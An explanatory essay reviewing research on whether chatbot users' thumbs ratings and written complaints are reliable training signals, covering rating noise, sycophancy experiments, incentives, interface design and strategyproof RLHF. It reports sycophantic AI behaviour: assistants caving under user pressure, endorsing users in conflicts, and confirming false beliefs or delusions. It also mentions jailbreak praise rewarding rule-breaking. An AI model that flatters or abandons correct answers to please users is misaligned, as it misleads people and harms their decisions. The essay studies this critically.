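If users know things that outside judges don't, their feedback should help a model fix its answers. Researchers have tested this mostly on feedback that users write in the conversation, such as "no, I said Tuesday", because public chat logs contain plenty of it. They disagree about how useful this feedback is.

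Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the feedback in users' messages was noisy. They studied two public collections of chats: LMSYS, which people mostly used to test models, and WildChat, which they mostly used for everyday tasks. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. In LMSYS, praise often came from users who were trying to jailbreak the model (talk it out of its safety rules) and encouraged it when it complied. Training a model on all praise would therefore reward some of the answers its developer most wants to prevent.

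Liu and colleagues then took answers that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each, one using the complaint and one using only the original question. On LMSYS, a reward model given the complaint scored the complaint-based version higher 48% of the time, compared with 19% for a reward model given only the question.

Training on the new answers gave mixed results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short test questions, the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna scored 6.86 after training on complaint-based answers from WildChat and 6.38 after training on answers written from the question alone. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it scored lower with the complaint-based answers, at 23.4 compared with 28.0. Mistral, another model of the same size, showed a similar split, and its WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

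The experiment closest to training on thumbs ratings used KTO, a training method that needs only answers marked good or bad. Liu and colleagues marked WildChat answers good if the user responded with praise and bad if the user complained. After training, Mistral improved on both MT-Bench and WildBench. Vicuna hardly changed on MT-Bench, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3.

Some of this noise came from the method used to find feedback rather than from users. When Liu and colleagues tested their automatic detector on whole conversations, it found only about 36% of the messages containing feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Thumbs-down ratings avoid this source of error because they don't have to be detected in the text.

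Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers compare answers. They took 1,000 real complaints and asked models to revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. An AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the complaint and 89% when it saw it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 26% without the complaint and 53% with it.

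The benefit largely vanished when an AI judge simply picked the better of two revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. An analysis of revisions to deliberately damaged answers suggested a possible reason. Without feedback, models made more changes to style, such as tone and layout, and the judge seemed to reward these even when the error remained. Judges also did worse on errors that a model of similar ability had failed to fix unaided. The researchers speculate that users supply information the models don't have.

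This is a good objection to the 19% result, where the reward model was not shown the complaint, but it is weaker against the 48% result, where the model was shown it. The objection may also apply to the WildBench scores, since GPT-4 assigned them and could have the same blind spot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers but did not train any, so they have not shown that training on the feedback would work.

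Their real-data figures also rest on weak human agreement. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases in which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On 65 real cases, two of which the human annotator found too unfamiliar to judge, kappa between the annotator and the AI judge was 0.24. If chance produced 50% agreement, this kappa would correspond to 62% agreement. On the damaged answers, where the correct fix was known, kappa was 0.81.

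In the real cases, the judge checked whether a revision had addressed the user's complaint, which only one of the two writers had seen. If the user was mistaken and the model adopted the mistake, the revision could still count as a success. The researchers call the measure an approximation on real data. The gain from 70% to 89% is therefore good evidence that models can use what users tell them, but weaker evidence that the answers became more accurate.

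Much of the feedback also concerned one person's wishes. Before the test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to check whether each complaint would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan has a legitimate complaint, but a chatbot that learned from it to make all pasta vegan would annoy other users. Written complaints can be sorted this way, but a thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the user wanted a vegan recipe or thought the recipe was bad.

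### Feedback that says only "wrong"

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested feedback similar to a thumbs-down. They took answers to hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and planted an error in each, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a necessary step. They told the model how to fix the error, told it what the problem was, or said only that the answer was wrong.

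| Feedback on the planted error | Larger model fixed | Smaller model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" and nothing more | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Being told only "wrong" raised the smaller model's success rate by about ten points, a third of the gain from a full correction. The larger model gained about three points, which could be mostly chance because this test used about 400 questions. The larger model's results also varied with the type of error. When the planted error reversed cause and effect, being told "wrong" lowered its success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%.

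These figures make the thumbs-down look more useful than it is, because the model was told an answer was wrong only when it was. On BlenderBot, about half of the disliked messages were fine by the crowdworkers' standard, so a model that trusted those clicks would have looked for errors that weren't there. The experiment also gave the model feedback while it was revising the same answer, whereas a click used for training has to improve later answers to other people's questions.

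### Would the same person click the same way twice?

A simpler reason ratings can disagree with an outside judge is that the rater might have answered differently on another day. Researchers measure this consistency over time, called test-retest reliability, by asking the same person to rate the same thing again.

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days to compare the same pairs of answers, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes were to saying that the answers were about the same, rather than to preferring the other answer. With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Still, the participants were judging answers to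 their own questions, so one would expect their preferences to be consistent.

A simple model shows what this does to agreement with anyone else. Suppose each person has a stable preference but reports the opposite with probability $e$, independently each time. Two reports from the same person then match with probability

$$(1-e)^2+e^2$$

At $e=0.2$ this is 68%, and a judge who always knew the person's stable preference would match a single report only 80% of the time. If $e$ were that high for thumbs ratings, even that judge would disagree with one click in five.

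On a finer scale, one person's scores for nearly identical exchanges can differ widely. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a public dataset of rated chats, for such cases. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

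Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these cases differently. Almost nobody has a real opinion about a routine greeting, so the score people give when required to rate one is close to random. The answer about West could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which of these the rater thinks of first. Carelessness surely explains some of the changes, but the researchers report that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. A thumbs rating would hide the drop from 87 to 54 if both scores meant "good enough", but it would record the change from 10 to 100 as a switch from thumbs-down to thumbs-up.

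Wu found that people may not notice when someone reverses their choice. After some comparisons, the screen showed participants the answer they had rejected, labelled it as their choice, and asked why it was better. Participants did not object in 91% of 200 such trials. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet. Some people probably noticed and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of the switch. A fluent reason in a thumbs-down comment box therefore does not prove that the person held that view before writing it.

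How consistent people's ratings are depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings stayed highly stable when they later saw the same pairs in reverse order. But different people agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. So people can disagree because each consistently applies their own standard. Asking the same person again would never reveal this disagreement, and a company that discarded only inconsistent raters would not remove it.

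Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, faced the same problem long before chatbots. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, asked people to rate films more than once. The typical difference between a person's ratings of the same film (root-mean-square error) ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, and the order of the films and the timing of the ratings affected it. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* measured this inconsistency on a commercial film site. The "magic barrier" is the lowest prediction error that any algorithm can expect to reach, given that users rate inconsistently. *Is seeing believing?* raised the concern that recommendations may shape the opinions people then report.

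A similar limit applies to a reward model trained on thumbs. If its predictions match held-out clicks 75% of the time, some of the 25% that don't match may reflect inconsistent ratings, which training could not fix. We don't know how much, because none of these studies asked users of a live chatbot to give a thumbs rating to the same answer twice. Voluntary clicks may be more consistent than the choices in these experiments. Most people click on very few answers, presumably those they feel strongly about, and strong preferences were more repeatable in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

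Most rated chatbot answers will only ever have one rating, because a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user. On film sites, thousands of people can rate the same film, so their passing moods average out. A reward model can partly make up for the lack of repeated ratings by pooling ratings of similar answers.

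## Do users reward pleasing answers over correct ones?

Pooling many ratings averages out people's passing moods, but it doesn't remove a preference that most raters share, such as liking answers that agree with them.

A thumbs-up can reflect whether the answer was correct, how pleasant it was to read, or how much it helped the user later. For example, a user whose business plan contains a costing mistake would enjoy hearing the plan praised, even though the praise would be wrong. Correctly pointing out the mistake would disappoint them, and they might be grateful only months later. A correct answer can also do little lasting good, as when a student copies a worked solution and learns nothing from it.

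Users can prefer correct answers and still push a model towards false ones. Suppose they give a thumbs-up to 90% of answers that are correct and pleasant, 75% of those that are wrong but pleasant, 70% of those that are correct but unpleasant, and 40% of those that are wrong and unpleasant. Correct answers get more thumbs-ups whether or not they are pleasant, yet a reward model trained on these ratings would score a wrong but pleasant answer above a correct but unpleasant one. This does no harm if the chatbot can be both correct and pleasant, since those answers score highest, but it becomes a problem when people dislike the correction itself.

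### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both how well an assistant stuck to the truth and what people thought of it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with three different sets of instructions, plus a baseline with no special instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to lead with agreement and raise concerns gently. The "hard-sycophantic" version had to back down when challenged and never tell users they were wrong.

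The researchers measured accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After the assistant answered, a simulated user repeatedly challenged it and argued for a different answer. The objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, and the hard-sycophantic version, which had been instructed to give in, 8.7%. The baseline's 59.6% is more worrying because it had no such instruction. All four versions had about the same knowledge, since each scored 53% or 54% on exam-style questions with no user pushing a view.

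In the approval study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version of the assistant, then rated the conversation on five-point scales. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. In a separate study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using the assistant's feedback. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5, with no indication of which assistant had been used.

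| Assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Respect, compared with objective | Gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | +0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 | +0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 | +0.24 |

People liked the most accurate assistant least and trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. The policy questions had no correct answers, though, so people were not knowingly preferring false ones. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they can't tell whether the same people would have rated an assistant lower for correcting them on a fact. The objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and to stop once it had made its point, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its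 disagreement.

Neither sycophantic version of the assistant scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust, and the baseline had the highest average satisfaction of the four versions, possibly because it was already very agreeable. On a set of questions about language research, it took the user's side 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Approval may therefore rise as an assistant becomes more agreeable and then level off.

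The emails improved by about the same amount with every assistant. People who worked with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic one, but the final scores showed no detectable difference. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since 64% of participants called their English advanced. Naveed and Fain report no satisfaction ratings for the writing study, so it doesn't show whether people preferred gentler feedback on their own work.

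Sycophancy did hurt users on a harder task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used an assistant to find faults in machine-learning programs. A highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much, and they performed poorly. Most of them didn't notice the sycophancy, so they couldn't rate the assistant down for it.

### Agreement or a friendly tone?

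Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied tone and agreement separately in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a *Science* paper reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

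The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing reply, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Dilemmas, tone varied (804 people) | Dilemmas, supposed author varied (801 people) | Live chat about own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
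| Likely to come back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, agreement from the AI made people feel about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the AI had disagreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with.

Some of the replies were warm and human-like, and others were neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, how good they thought the reply was or whether they would come back. So people gave higher ratings because the reply took their side, not simply because it sounded friendly. This suggests that a company could remove its chatbot's unearned agreement and keep its warm manner, though it might lose some approval.

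These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and left out neutral replies because people often read them as mild support. The gap in ratings could therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as liking for praise. In the live chats, only the participant knew what had happened, and some participants may have been in the right. All participants were in the United States, and ideas about when to apologise may differ elsewhere.

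### Pleasant now, useful later

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. It presented several points of view without taking the user's side, and a second pass removed any leftover praise. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans took part, and most of them discussed personal dilemmas with one version of an AI in 12 sessions. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

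People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and were more willing to act on its advice. But compared with the neutral group, they felt no better understood by other people, showed no more intellectual humility (willingness to accept that one may be wrong) and spent about the same amount of time with others. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though the difference was small and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory. The study is therefore better evidence that flattery brought no later benefit than that it did lasting harm.

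In a shorter experiment by the same researchers, 391 people rated separate kinds of support after one conversation. The sycophantic AI scored higher than the neutral one for making people feel cared for and valued, by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations. For practical information and new perspectives, the gap was only 0.07 and could easily be chance. People could tell comfort from information when asked to rate each separately, but a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down would have combined them into one higher rating.

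Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants and choose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45.4% chose the neutral or the challenging assistant.

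People can also mark down help that improves their work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant. One brief was about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a large company. For their first brief, 153 participants had to work through panels before the AI wrote a draft. The panels asked who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to divide up the task. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window beside an editable document. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

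The panels improved the first brief a little. After the researchers removed the formatting, a language model scored each essay from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. Essays written with the panels averaged 0.089 points higher, or about 0.29 standard deviations. Human raters, who read 107 of the essays across both tasks, found a larger difference of 0.44 points for the first brief. But they saw the original formatting, and the extra headings in essays written with the panels may account for some of that difference.

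The improvement took time. Participants with the panels spent 27.84 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.35 for the others. They also found the work more demanding, felt less in control and rated the AI's helpfulness 0.342 points lower on a five-point scale.

Some of the benefit came only after they had given that rating. On the second brief, the people who had used the panels scored slightly higher again, by 0.070 points, and now took about as long as everyone else (10.78 minutes versus 10.62). They had also learned to give the AI clearer instructions. Three days later, 64.6% of them could recall the topic of their first essay, compared with 45.6% of the others. Only 159 people answered the follow-up, so the recall result is much less certain than the rest.

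The lower helpfulness rating may have been reasonable. For someone with a deadline, a gain of less than a tenth of a point isn't worth eleven and a half more minutes. A worker who planned to write fifty such briefs might see it differently, since the extra time was needed only once and the skill seemed to last, at least until the next task. People rating straight after the first brief could not take that into account.

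### What Claude users gave a thumbs-up

All of these experiments paid their participants, and none used a thumbs button. The best evidence from a deployed product is the analysis of Claude ratings by Sharma and colleagues, who did not follow users from one conversation to the next. They used a language model to find conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements, or act in ways that didn't fit their own values. Examples include an AI confirming a user's suspicion of being followed, declaring a partner "toxic", or writing all of someone's romantic messages.

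Each of these kinds of conversation had a higher positivity rate than rated conversations overall. The researchers found the same pattern across all the topics they checked, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate conversations about, say, relationships more generously than those about code.

The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The positivity rate was well below average where users had visibly acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't really theirs. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then come back to say "I regretted it instantly". The rate stayed above average where users had taken on false beliefs, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory. Most of those users still believed what they had been told, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

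The result shows only that people mark a conversation down when they discover the harm and return to the same chat to say so. The signs that the classifier looked for often included expressions of regret, so it tended to pick out people who were already unhappy. It would have missed someone who sent a disastrous message and never mentioned it again. The cases involving false beliefs are more telling, because a person who holds a false belief has no reason to feel misled.

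The ratings also apply to whole conversations. A user might have liked nineteen sensible answers and barely noticed the twentieth, which confirmed a delusion. The researchers also had no comparison showing how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. A lonely person might have given that a thumbs-up too. The data therefore shows that users rate potentially harmful conversations highly, but not that they do so because of the harmful part.

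Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model to choose among the answers. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it did not simply reproduce users' thumbs ratings. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were harmful. It did not favour harmful answers as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest, but it did little to screen them out.

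### How widespread is the preference?

People's choices in large preference datasets favour agreement less strongly than these experiments might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of people's choices between pairs of answers. For each pair, a language model judged which answer agreed more with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

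In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from different models, people chose the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the other 51.8% of comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

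Much of this preference for agreement was harmless, because agreement often won when the user was right. On valid factual claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 14.2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple story that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

Chatbot Arena also has the strongest evidence against that reassurance. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap rose to 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Arena voters are the most similar of the three groups to people who rate answers in a chatbot, because they ask their own questions and choose what they personally like. The 23.4 figure may rest on only slightly more than 100 comparisons, since the researchers reported every group above that size.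 The answers also usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways. Still, evidence that trained annotators or paid crowdworkers resist flattery does not show that a chatbot's own users will.

### When is liking a pleasant answer a mistake?

Users are entitled to care about tone. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may need the facts put gently. If two answers contain the same facts, the gentler one is better, and a thumbs-up for it is accurate. The buttons aren't only for rating truth, so a company shouldn't treat every preference for kindness as an error.

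As with honest disagreement, whether such a preference is a measurement error depends on what the company wants to measure. The lower satisfaction with Naveed and Fain's objective assistant is useful information if the company wants to know whether people enjoyed the conversation, but a company that used the same ratings to judge which assistant is more reliable would choose the wrong one. That would not be the participants' mistake, since nobody had asked them about reliability.

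Some ratings fail by the user's own standards. A reasonable test is whether the person would keep the rating after learning a relevant fact they didn't know when they clicked. The entrepreneur who gave a thumbs-up to praise for a plan with a costing mistake would probably take it back. So would the Claude user who regretted sending a message, if they had liked the draft. A worker who found the planning panels unhelpful might keep the low rating even after hearing about the slightly better essay, because the time mattered more. Someone who preferred a respectful debate about the four-day week wasn't missing any relevant fact.

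The personal conflicts are harder to classify because a forum's verdict on who behaved badly is a social judgement that people can reasonably reject. But Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who liked a reply that left out this relevant information might have rated it differently after hearing the other side.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't record what the user knew or would have thought later. A company can investigate this for a sample of ratings by checking the facts independently or asking people again after a few weeks. For questions with checkable answers, it can also measure accuracy separately and use the ratings only to measure how people felt.

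Even accurate ratings can teach a chatbot to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the chatbot agrees, and the user gives it a thumbs-up. The answer is correct, so the rating is fair. Most of what people tell a chatbot may well be true, so agreement will often earn deserved approval. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model can learn from such data that agreement in general is rewarded. It may then agree just as readily with a user who says the capital is Sydney.

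## What incentives do users have to rate carefully, carelessly or falsely?

Users could avoid rewarding a false answer by checking it before rating it. But checking takes their own time, while any improvement to the model benefits everyone who uses it. Economists call this a free-rider problem because each person does best by leaving the work to others, so too little of it gets done.

### What a careful rating costs

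Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and the user values their time at $15 an hour, so the check costs them 50 cents. Suppose also that the rating improves the next model slightly, and that this improvement is worth $10 in total, shared equally among a million users. The users as a group gain $9.50 after subtracting the cost of the check, but the user who checked receives only a thousandth of a cent in benefit.

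Clicking without checking takes about a second and costs 0.4 cents, which is still about 400 times the rater's share of the benefit. A purely self-interested user would therefore not rate anything, so people who do click must get something else out of it. If marking down an annoying answer brings relief worth one cent, that is enough to justify a quick click but not a two-minute check.

Careful rating takes less effort when the user has to check the answer anyway. A programmer who has run the chatbot's code already knows whether it works, so rating it accurately takes only a click. Users in small groups also have more reason to rate carefully. If ten colleagues share an assistant that learns from their ratings, and a careful rating is still worth $10 in total, each of them gains $1, which is more than the 50 cents it costs to rate carefully.

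Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, start from a similar idea in organisational psychology: people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the mental effort, time and social downsides. The researchers interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including the difficulty of verifying answers. They then built an interface with six aids to overcome these barriers. In a test with 20 people, participants gave more frequent and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. But a thumbs-down, unlike written feedback, usually can't get the user a better answer at once.

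Many people say they give feedback to help. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 152 ChatGPT users why they had last sent written comments, and scored the motives with extra weight for each person's main one. "Contribute to AI development" scored 159, commenting on their own use of the chatbot 94, reporting a fault 74, and social or ethical concerns 32. These were early users, some of them recruited on forums for AI enthusiasts, and people may describe their own motives generously.

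Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, 26.9% said they lacked the time or interest. Only one was dissatisfied with ChatGPT but thought feedback would not lead to improvements. So people notice the time and effort that rating takes, but few give their own negligible influence as the reason for not rating.

A company can also offer users a personal reward for feedback. In late 2022, OpenAI ran a competition for written feedback on ChatGPT's risks and gave each winner $500 in credits. Users have a reason to take care when only the best reports win prizes, but paying them for every thumbs rating would encourage them to click quickly.

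### What else a click can mean

Some users rate answers to vent. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, assumes that users press thumbs-down when frustrated and wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. That is conjecture, but Au (2026), in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources*, draws on two decades of collecting product feedback. When researchers asked people why they had left a negative rating, some said they had clicked by accident or misread the scale. Others disliked how the response looked, and some were angry at a different product. Au gives no counts and isn't writing only about chatbots, but these accounts show how users can give a thumbs-down to an answer with nothing wrong with it.

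Some users click to say thank you or goodbye. Han and colleagues documented this for hearts on Meta AI, and it probably happens with thumbs too. These clicks can be misread as praise for the last answer when the user liked the whole conversation, or as proof of success when the user is only thanking the chatbot for trying. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from users' reactions, tries to avoid such mistakes by classing thanks for effort, sarcasm and silence as unclear in its scoring instructions. But a thumbs-up from a grateful user whose problem remains unsolved still enters the data as a 1.

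Users may also give a thumbs-down to punish a refusal. Frik and colleagues found "overactive refusal" among the reasons users can select on feedback forms, so at least one company expects such complaints. The rating is useful if the chatbot refused a harmless request, but if it rightly refused to help with something dangerous, the rating pushes the model towards helping next time. It is unknown how often users mark down refusals they know to be right.

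People may rate answers to make the chatbot adapt to them personally, though this too is only a conjecture. They could easily believe that ratings work this way, since most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain whether a rating changes the model for everyone or only adjusts that user's own results. Someone in London who marks down a recipe for using American cups may think they are changing a personal setting, even if the company uses the click to train a model shared with cooks in Chicago.

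Requests for feedback can annoy people. Au admits to spending extra time looking for a way around a one-click question, partly because answering would "encourage the product team". Avoiding the question produces a missing rating rather than a false one. Some users presumably click anything to dismiss a question, though this is conjecture. It should happen more with pop-ups than with thumbs beneath an answer, because users can ignore the thumbs.

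Finally, users may have a stake in the answers they rate. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that people give higher ratings to replies that take their side.

### How the interface changes the rating

The design of the buttons affects how much effort rating takes and what people think they are rating. Frik and colleagues studied this for eBay, which uses AI to write product descriptions and recommend purchases. eBay funded the work and employs two of the four researchers, but the other two planned and ran the user tests.

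The researchers first inspected 40 AI products, eight of which collected no feedback. The other 32 almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Their forms often gave users no personal reason to respond. A promise that feedback will "help improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three feedback tools against 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find and how clearly it was worded.

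The team then built a prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users aged 36 to 70. Each watched a clip of an AI feature, imagined that something had gone wrong, and used the prototype to report it. All of them noticed the thumbs below an answer, but they disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that answer or to the whole feature. A thumbs-down on a good product description could therefore be a complaint about the tool that wrote it.

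Some participants who wanted to report a serious problem, such as harmful content, first looked for a reporting option or customer support rather than using the thumbs, especially if they assumed that the thumbs only registered a vote. Thumbs data may therefore miss some of the worst answers even when users care enough to report them.

After a thumbs-down, the prototype offered eight short reasons and a text box, all optional. It then showed a thank-you message with a link that let users unsend the feedback for about six seconds. Most participants liked having ready-made reasons, and some said a form designed for AI features made them more confident that eBay would act on what they sent. Many didn't notice the unsend link until the researchers pointed it out, though several thought it could help someone who had clicked "in the heat of the moment".

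Six seconds is long enough to undo an accidental rating but too short to find out that a recipe doesn't work. Many existing products offered no way to correct a mistaken rating. In 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback even after learning something new.

Frik and colleagues advise against labelling the buttons "Helpful" or "Like", because these words may draw attention to usefulness or appearance and away from problems such as bias. They also recommend making it clear that the extra questions are optional, since users who think they are compulsory may leave without submitting even the thumb rating. Both are sensible ways to prevent confusion, but the study doesn't show that a clearer form makes people rate more accurately. Its participants were paid $50 and described imaginary problems, and the researchers didn't compare ratings with the quality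 of the answers.

### Exaggerating to get one's way

Strategic rating means giving false ratings to move a model towards one's real preferences. A strategic rater, unlike a vandal, wants the chatbot to improve by their own standards.

Suppose five people tell a company how long a chatbot's answers should be, and the company uses the average. They want 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 words. If everyone is honest, the answers are 200 words long. If the person who wants 300 words asks for 800, the average rises to 300, the length they wanted.

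If the median, the middle value, is used, that lie changes nothing, because 200 is still in the middle. The person could move the median only by asking for fewer than 200 words, which would make the answers shorter. Anyone who wants exactly 200 words already gets them. As long as each person prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, nobody can gain by lying. But the median offers less protection against fake accounts. If the same person opens two more accounts and asks for 800 words from each, the median of the seven requests rises to 250.

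A thumbs rating has only two values, so users can't exaggerate a single click in this way, but they can exaggerate over many clicks. Suppose ten users each rate the same number of long and short answers. Nine slightly prefer long ones, giving a thumbs-up to 90% of the long answers and 80% of the short ones. The tenth has the opposite taste. If everyone is honest, long answers get a thumbs-up 89% of the time and short ones 81%. If the tenth user instead marks every long answer down and every short one up, long answers get 81% and short ones 82%. A company that used each user's ratings to count how many users preferred each length would still find nine to one in favour of long answers.

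One person's exaggerated rating would hardly matter among a million raters, so users have little reason to lie in this way, just as they have little reason to rate carefully. They gain most from strategic rating where few people rate, such as in a company's internal assistant or on an obscure topic. They have no reason to do it in a chatbot that learns separately for each user, since there are no other users to outvote. How often people rate strategically in real products is unknown.

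### The price of making honesty the best policy

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether RLHF can have this property. They assumed that $k$ people each choose between the answers in $n$ fixed pairs, and that person $i$ values answer $y$ to prompt $x$ according to

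$$r_i(x,y)=\theta_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of $d$ known features of the answer, which might include its length or politeness, and $\theta_i$ contains the weight that person $i$ puts on each one. Honest choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these weights. A strategic person chooses as if they had different weights, to influence the final model. The developer wants the model that gives people the highest average value.

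Let $J_i$ be the average value that person $i$ gets from the trained model. If $D_i$ is that person's honest data, $\tilde D_i$ any dishonest version and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's data, a strategyproof method $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i,D_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\big]$$

for every person and every possible lie.

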